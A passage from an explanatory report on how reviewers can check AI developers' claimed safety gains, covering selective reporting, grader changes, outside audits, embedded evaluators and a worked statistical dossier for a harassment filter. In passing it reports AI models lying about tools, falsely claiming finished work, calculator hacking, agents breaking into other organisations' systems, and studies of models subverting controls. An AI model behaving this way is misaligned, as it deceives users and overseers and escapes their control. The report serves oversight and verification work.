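The researchers' own tests show why one result is not enough. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of questions on potentially dangerous chemistry correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but they knew less about the chemistry than the other two models. A reader who saw only the compliance rates could not tell whether a model was safe because of its safeguards or because it had little dangerous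 knowledge. All these models are now old, so the table can't be used to judge what the companies publish today.

Reed and colleagues compared three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with a checklist for tests of chemical and biological risk. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, so each company could improve by copying the others. None of the reports stated concretely what result would have shown its conclusions to be wrong, which would be the most damaging omission for a claimed safety gain.

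Some omissions are deliberate. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models, using a scale of 0 to 3 for the detail on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. The average was 0.77, and coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined. In interviews, one employee of a developer called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies do not want to look bad on the environment, "so they just don't report anything".

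Outside evaluations in the same study averaged 2.64, but the comparison favors them because the researchers found them by searching for work on each subject. A paper that ignored bias was therefore unlikely to enter the sample for bias. The researchers also conducted only ten interviews, though these establish that some developers leave things out for reputational reasons, which could not be learned from a count of missing results.

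A missing score is ambiguous on its own. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), developers of leading models often stop reporting a test because their models have saturated it, but they may also stop because of cost or because the result would not suit their marketing. Developers could remove the ambiguity by stating their reason in one sentence.

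Outsiders can rarely fill these gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results on AI models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. And 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

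Outsiders also can't be sure which system a result describes. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published safety figures, but none gave customers a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the safety report. A developer can therefore report a gain accurately and later change the filter or system prompt that produced it, and outsiders wouldn't know that the figure no longer applied.

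### Remedies and their limits

Preregistration, which OpenAI used for its GPT-5.4 forecasts, still allows some selection. A developer can run a private pilot and register only what worked, or register ten plans and publicise one. A plan counts as a prediction only if it covers data that nobody has collected yet, and the developer should publish a result for every plan it registers.

Freezing the grader means using the same model, instructions and threshold for both measurements. This can't last forever. Companies retire the models they use as graders, and a grader may work badly on a new model's style of answer. When the developer has to switch, it should have both graders label both sets of responses. Here is an invented example, in harmful responses per 100,000 turns:

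| | Old system | New system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 60 | 45 | −25% |
| New grader | 40 | 36 | −10% |

A developer that scored the old system with the old grader and the new system with the new one would report a 40% fall, from 60 to 36, that neither grader would show if applied to both systems. OpenAI avoided this mistake by recomputing GPT-5's test scores after changing its graders.

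Publishing results for every category makes a bad one harder to hide, but whoever draws up the list can still leave categories out. A developer can also bury a serious rise in one category among 200 trivial ones. It should therefore keep the same list across releases, explain every removal, and put the outcome it named in advance at the top.

The developer should also publish results for safety measures that failed. If a company tries ten useless filters and tests each at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to work, and the published study of that filter may look flawless. American car makers that tested a technology for off-cycle credits had to submit any other data they had considered, and a reviewer could require the same of AI developers. Outsiders cannot verify that a company has disclosed every test, and a large company may run hundreds of small experiments.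 A workable rule would cover every measure that the company tested on real users for the same purpose.

A developer can also have good reasons to depart from its plan, so it needs to log any changes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* replaced the statistical model in its preregistered plan and recorded this as a numbered deviation. The study also could not control the randomness of GPT-5.2's answers as intended, so it repeated the analysis without that model. The largest effect barely changed, from 7.3 percentage points to 7.4, but the statistical significance of the results for two other types of scaffold did. A log shows readers which changes to check, but those changes can still bias the results, so the developer should publish the results from before and after each one.

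Masters and colleagues suggest preserving the full record of each test run, with a "drops manifest" that lists what the score left out and why. Others can then apply a different scoring rule to the same evidence. When the researchers rescored the published records of GAP, a tool-safety study, they found that 20.6% of the agent responses certified as safe included forbidden tool calls.

### Attackers and users' privacy

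Developers can object that so much disclosure would help attackers, but that depends on what they disclose. The prompts that got past a filter, its exact threshold and the grader's full instructions would be useful to someone trying to get around it. A table of failure rates is much less useful, although a high rate might suggest where to try first. A developer can publish the rates at once and hold back the working attacks, at least until it has fixed the weakness.

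The checklist that Reed and colleagues used lets a developer withhold a sensitive detail and still meet the criterion, provided the developer discloses the omission and a third party attests to the missing information. They also note that a developer can publish a single test question with the dangerous parts removed, which tells readers a good deal about the test while revealing very little to attackers.

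Before it knows the results, the developer should decide which kinds of information it will withhold. If it publishes the rate for violent wrongdoing when the rate falls, it can't plausibly claim that publishing the same rate is a security risk when the rate rises.

Privacy is a strong reason to withhold conversations, which can identify people even without their names, but a weak reason to withhold aggregate rates. Very small groups need more care, because a count of two harmful responses among the users of one school's chatbot might point to particular pupils. The developer can combine such groups or report "fewer than ten", provided it treats good and bad results the same way.

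## Checking the claim independently and deciding on credit

The best evidence for checking the harassment filter is in private conversations held by the company that wants the credit. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a study for OpenAI, point out that AI companies usually cannot share these conversations with outside researchers. Users' privacy is a good reason to withhold them, but doing so also protects a developer whose evidence is weak.

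### Four levels of checking

An outsider can check a claim in several ways, which differ in how much the outsider still has to take on trust:

| Level | What the outsider does | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report | Checks the reasoning and arithmetic and looks for missing results | Every measurement |
| Rerun on public data | Tests the system on published conversations, with and without the measure | That those conversations resemble real use |
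| Send code | Writes the grading instructions and analysis, which the developer runs on private data | That the developer ran them on the right data |
| Audit samples and logs | Draws a sample, reads it and compares it with the logs | That the logs are complete |

A reader can spot a missing category or a switched grader, but can't confirm from the text alone that a rate is correct. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged, among other things, whether the report gave enough information to support its claims. The section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and a survey of model use within the company. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but most readers don't have that access.

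An outsider needs access to the system both with and without the safety measure to rerun the comparison on public data. Developers can arrange this, as OpenAI did when it gave METR (2026) the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. A reviewer should ask whether a tester under such terms could have published an unfavourable result.

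Anthropic has tried the third level. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies of real Claude use. They tested and revised their settings on public conversations, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Anthropic then ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, excluding Team, Enterprise and API customers. The researchers received totals, not conversations, and analysed them independently. Anthropic believes nobody outside an AI company had publicly done this with the company's usage data before.

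The same arrangement would suit the harassment filter, with some changes. The sample would need to be larger, since even detecting the filter's effect takes about 366,000 turns in each group. An independent reader would also need to check the flagged responses, because false alarms can't be identified from totals alone. The outsider could ask the developer to mix in a few hundred invented conversations with known labels and see whether the totals reflect them. That would catch an error in the software but not a dishonest developer, who would know which conversations were invented.

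Only the fourth level lets an outsider check the data directly. It is also the hardest to reconcile with users' privacy, so an auditor would normally work on the company's premises with a small sample stripped of names.

### OpenAI's test of public conversations

WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave users free access to the models, and the users agreed to let them publish the transcripts without identifying details. Sheahan and Carroll wanted to know whether an outsider could use WildChat instead of private data for deployment simulation, OpenAI's method of having a model answer past conversations.

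Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, each write a new final response. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared the misbehaviour rates with estimates from roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model.

For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the predictions were off by a factor of roughly three on average. If the real rate were 60 per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a prediction of 20 or 180. Across all five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is surprisingly good for conversations that are two or three years out of date, two thirds of which have at most two user messages. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on the WildChat conversations at about the real rate, although the behaviour didn't exist when people wrote them.

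Six categories connected with agents, including lying about tools, claiming to have finished work and promising to work in the background, had prediction errors about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. A few extreme misses must account for much of that figure, because these six categories make up about a third of the total and only one prediction in 20 was off by more than a factor of 11. The real rates also came from ChatGPT, where people give models far fewer agent tasks than in OpenAI's coding tool, so WildChat may be an even poorer guide to coding agents.

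Most outsiders can't see a model's private reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without it. The average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but predictions of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

A threefold error is far too large for a reviewer to confirm a 25% reduction by comparing a WildChat rate with the developer's production rate. Running the system on WildChat with and without the filter should work better, but Sheahan and Carroll did not test whether WildChat can predict the effect of a single safety measure. The nearest evidence is that WildChat's rankings of the five models within each category had an average correlation of 0.57 with the real rankings. That is better than chance, but a reviewer who relied on these rankings would often put two models in the wrong order.

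OpenAI validated the method on its own models, with its own grader and with production data that nobody else can see. The most important limitation is that the same grader scored both sets of conversations. If it misses half of all harassment in both, the two rates can agree perfectly while both are half the true rate. The result therefore shows that WildChat can approximate the rates OpenAI's grader would produce on real traffic, but not that it can approximate the true rates. OpenAI also ran the models with the product's safety systems in place, which an outsider using the API may be unable to do.

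In a further test, GPT-5.4 Thinking judged 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Sheahan and Carroll raise a similar worry here, that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models by "marking its own homework". The ranking hardly changed when they used o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, provides better support, since its results agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may mainly reflect general quality.

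### What outside evaluators may examine

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. They made these promises after the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so the evaluators are mainly concerned with dangerous behaviour rather than claimed improvements.

Anthropic has gone further so far. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR had begun to receive this access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly dispute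 a redaction. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish.

METR's remit is broad enough to include a safeguard's performance, but according to NDTV it can't access customer data. A shorter Reuters story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, mentions customer data only as something Anthropic may redact from a publication. The difference matters for a claimed gain in real use, because if METR can't read any conversations, it can check the developer's code and procedures but not whether the grader labelled the responses correctly.

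In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying the initial work will "focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". This focus leaves out how a safety measure affects ChatGPT's users.

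The evaluators' accounts confirm how specific the work is. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by six people into whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent on OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined. However, OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, can request redactions of non-public information and doesn't allow Transluce to publish results on models used only inside OpenAI. Transluce also describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

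Critics say this falls short of the September promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

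Conversations with staff are particularly useful for finding trials that a developer left out of its dossier. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information.

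Among the announced partners, Accenture has the role closest to checking a claimed safety gain. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work that includes testing safeguards and verifying Anthropic's safety commitments. But Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice to confirm a claim that Anthropic wants to advertise.

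### Rules on audits

In late September 2026, President Trump and several AI companies agreed to a voluntary White House accord that, as quoted by CNBC, calls for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI describes its own commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", in a statement quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That description would cover a test of whether a filter works, but also a check that the filter is switched on. Neither phrase requires a company to have a claimed gain confirmed before advertising it.

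State rules are also on the way. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help a reviewer find an auditor, but it doesn't determine what the auditor examines. An audit is useful here only if the auditor tests how well safeguards work. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its own safety plan could approve a company that installed the filter its plan called for, even if the filter doesn't work.

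A reviewer therefore shouldn't treat an embedded evaluator or a completed audit as confirmation of a safety gain. The developer has to commission a check of the gain separately. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a suitable method, in which the developer makes specific claims and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify each one. Apollo designed it for claims that a model isn't covertly working against its developer, but it would work just as well for a claim that a filter reduces harassment by a quarter.

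### Proposals to reward safety work

Few developers will pay for that check unless the credit is worth something. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that American politics currently favours rewards over mandates, and proposes several:

- a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the one that led drug companies to work on rare diseases;
- a tax reduction for customers who use certified AI systems, for example 10% of the price per token;
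- priority in government purchasing, quicker security clearances and simpler regulatory compliance for companies that lead on safety;
- a presidential medal and a public safety leaderboard.

These would need different amounts of evidence. A research credit pays for effort, so a company could receive it for an honest project that failed. The difficulty is telling safety research from work that makes models more capable. Arbel replies that companies already have every incentive to improve capability and would be irrational to divert a modest safety subsidy to it. But a company could collect the credit without diverting anything, by relabeling work it would have done anyway.

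A certificate that lowers the price for customers is a reward for results, so it needs the same kind of evidence as a safety requirement. Simpler compliance is even riskier because it may remove one protection on the basis of another, so it should require the strictest standard of proof.

The private testing on Chatbot Arena suggests that leaderboards can be gamed, although Arbel thinks prestige is hard to game because nobody can consistently fake the achievement needed to top one. He also cites an American workplace-safety scheme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average. That figure doesn't show how much the scheme improved safety, because safe workplaces may be more likely to join.

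Drug regulation is the best-known system in which a company has to prove a benefit. As Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe it in *An FDA for AI?*, a company runs trials and submits the results, and the regulator decides whether the company may sell the drug. After approval, the regulator can order more trials, change the label or withdraw the drug. This works partly because the product is a particular molecule and because a company can't easily hide that it is running a trial. Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI fits this system badly because regulators would struggle to define the product and don't know all the ways it could cause harm.

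These objections are weaker here because crediting one safety measure is a smaller decision than permitting the sale of a model. A reviewer can define the product as one version of a filter with one model and one threshold. Developers could still hide trials, but a scheme could reduce this problem by refusing credit for any trial that the developer hadn't registered before it began.

### A worked dossier

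Suppose the developer of the harassment filter applies for credit. The developer wants to advertise the gain, count a 25% reduction towards a safety requirement, and stop reviewing accounts that other users report for harassment. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Part of the dossier | What the developer submits |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 3 of the filter, at its default threshold, reduces turns that help a user harass a real person by at least 25% among adults using the consumer app in English |
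| Comparator | The same model and system prompt without the filter, with users assigned at random, from day 7 to day 21 |
| Corrected rate | 60 per 100,000 turns without the filter and 44 with it, a fall of 27% |
| 95% interval | A fall of between 14% and 37% |
| Side effects | Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.00% to 1.04%, with an interval for the rise of 0.00 to 0.08 percentage points against a permitted 0.1 |
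| Missing traffic | The 35% of eligible turns that come from people who don't share their data |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer paid a university team a fixed fee to check the analysis, and one member had done consulting for the developer |

The developer sampled a million turns from each group, almost all from different users. The grader flagged 620 turns without the filter and 440 with it. People who didn't know which group a turn came from read every flagged turn and confirmed 480 of the 620 and 330 of the 440.

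To estimate how many harmful responses the grader missed, the team also used 500 harmful responses from each group that people had found without the grader's help. The grader caught 400 of the 500 unfiltered ones (80%) and 375 of the 500 filtered ones (75%), so the corrected totals are 480/0.80 = 600 and 330/0.75 = 440. Without this correction, the developer would have reported a fall of 31% instead of 27%, because the grader was slightly worse at detecting the harassment that got past the filter.

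The interval has to allow for chance in both the counts and the grader's sensitivity. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of the ratio between the two rates is

√(1/480 + 1/330 + 0.20/(0.80 × 500) + 0.25/(0.75 × 500)) ≈ 0.079.

The ratio is 440/600, or 0.733. Dividing and multiplying it by *e*^(1.96 × 0.079) gives 0.63 and 0.86, or falls of 37% and 14%.

If the reviewer had no other information about the filter, there would be about a 61% chance that the true reduction is at least 25% and about an 86% chance that it is at least 20%.

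### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When the reviewer should choose it |
|---|---|
| Full credit | The evidence meets the standard for the whole claim and every use requested |
| Limited credit | The evidence supports a smaller gain, a narrower group of users or a less risky use |
| Provisional credit | A gain is likely, and the developer can supply one specific missing piece of evidence by a set date |
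| No credit | The evidence is too weak, or the reviewer can't check it |

The filter should get limited credit. The thresholds suggested earlier are 50% for advertising, 75% for a requirement and 90% for relaxing another safeguard. Under these thresholds, the developer may advertise a reduction of about 25%, but it may count only a 20% reduction towards the requirement, because 61% is below the 75% needed to count the full 25%.

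It must keep reviewing reported accounts. Even the 20% reduction falls short of the 90% threshold, and the dossier doesn't show how many blocked users rephrased their requests and succeeded. Account reviews are likely to catch those users.

The credit covers only adults who use the app in English and share their data. If the filter had no effect on the other 35% of turns, and harassment was equally common there, the overall reduction would be about 17%. If its privacy terms allow, the developer could extend the scope by running the outside team's code on the missing turns and releasing only the totals.

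The conflict of interest doesn't invalidate the result, because the fee didn't depend on the findings and the consultant took no part in labelling. The reviewer should still have a different team check the renewal.

If the developer had claimed a 20% reduction only among users who share their data, and had asked only for it to count towards the requirement, the same evidence would have earned full credit.

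Provisional credit would suit a smaller trial. With 100,000 turns in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from a 53% fall to a 15% rise, but a few more weeks of data could show whether the gain is real. Meanwhile, the developer might advertise "early evidence" of a gain and take only actions it could quickly reverse. The reviewer should refuse a second extension, because otherwise a developer could keep provisional credit indefinitely.

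If the developer had measured the grader's sensitivity only on unfiltered responses, and had not let anyone outside the company read the flags, it would deserve no credit, but it could apply again with better evidence.

### Expiry and withdrawal

The reviewer might set the credit to expire after six months, or 30 days after the developer changes the main model, the filter or its threshold, whichever comes first. Thirty days gives the developer time to repeat the measurement on the new version.

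Repeating a randomised trial would mean taking the filter away from some users after the developer has shown that it works. For most renewals, the developer can instead apply the filter to a fresh sample of recorded responses that the model wrote before any filtering. The developer should also count the blocked users who rephrase their requests and succeed, since recorded responses can't show this.

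The decision should state in advance what would end the credit early:

- A repeat measurement can no longer show any reduction, or refusals of harmless requests exceed the permitted rise.
- The developer changed the system without telling the reviewer.
- An unreported trial or excluded result comes to light that would have changed the decision.
- The developer stops outsiders from checking the data.
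- People find a reliable way around the filter and the developer doesn't fix it within an agreed time.

If a repeat measurement shows a smaller gain, the reviewer can reduce the credit without withdrawing it. The developer still has the burden of proof at renewal, so the credit should lapse when a result is missing, even if nobody has shown that the filter stopped working.

If credit is withdrawn, the developer should correct any advertising that relied on the credit and replace the reduction it had counted towards the requirement. If a reviewer had allowed it to relax another safeguard because of the credit, the developer would have to restore that safeguard at once, so it should keep the safeguard in working order for as long as the credit lasts.

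### When the measurement becomes a standard test

Once several developers have applied for credit for similar filters, evaluators can combine the developers' methods into a standard test, as Euro NCAP intended with its awards. The test is ready when different teams get similar results from the same system and higher scores have predicted improvements in production for more than one developer. The reviewer should then stop giving separate credit for the gain.

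If a standard test uses a fixed set of harassing requests, a developer can train its model on similar ones until the score is nearly perfect, while users who phrase their requests differently get as many harmful answers as before. Tests built from public conversations, such as those in WildChat, are particularly vulnerable because anyone can train on them. Keeping the prompts secret helps only for a while, because an evaluator has to send them to the developer's system, which may record them.

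Evaluators can slow this down by drawing new prompts for every round and using a grader that no developer has trained against. They should also keep measuring production traffic at intervals. If scores rise over two successive releases and the production rate doesn't fall, the evaluators should replace the prompts.

The production rate can also become a target, since a developer can lower it by refusing more requests or through the reporting choices described earlier. The suite should therefore show refusals of harmless requests beside the harassment score. An outsider should also check the exclusions and the grader each time the production measurement counts towards a requirement.
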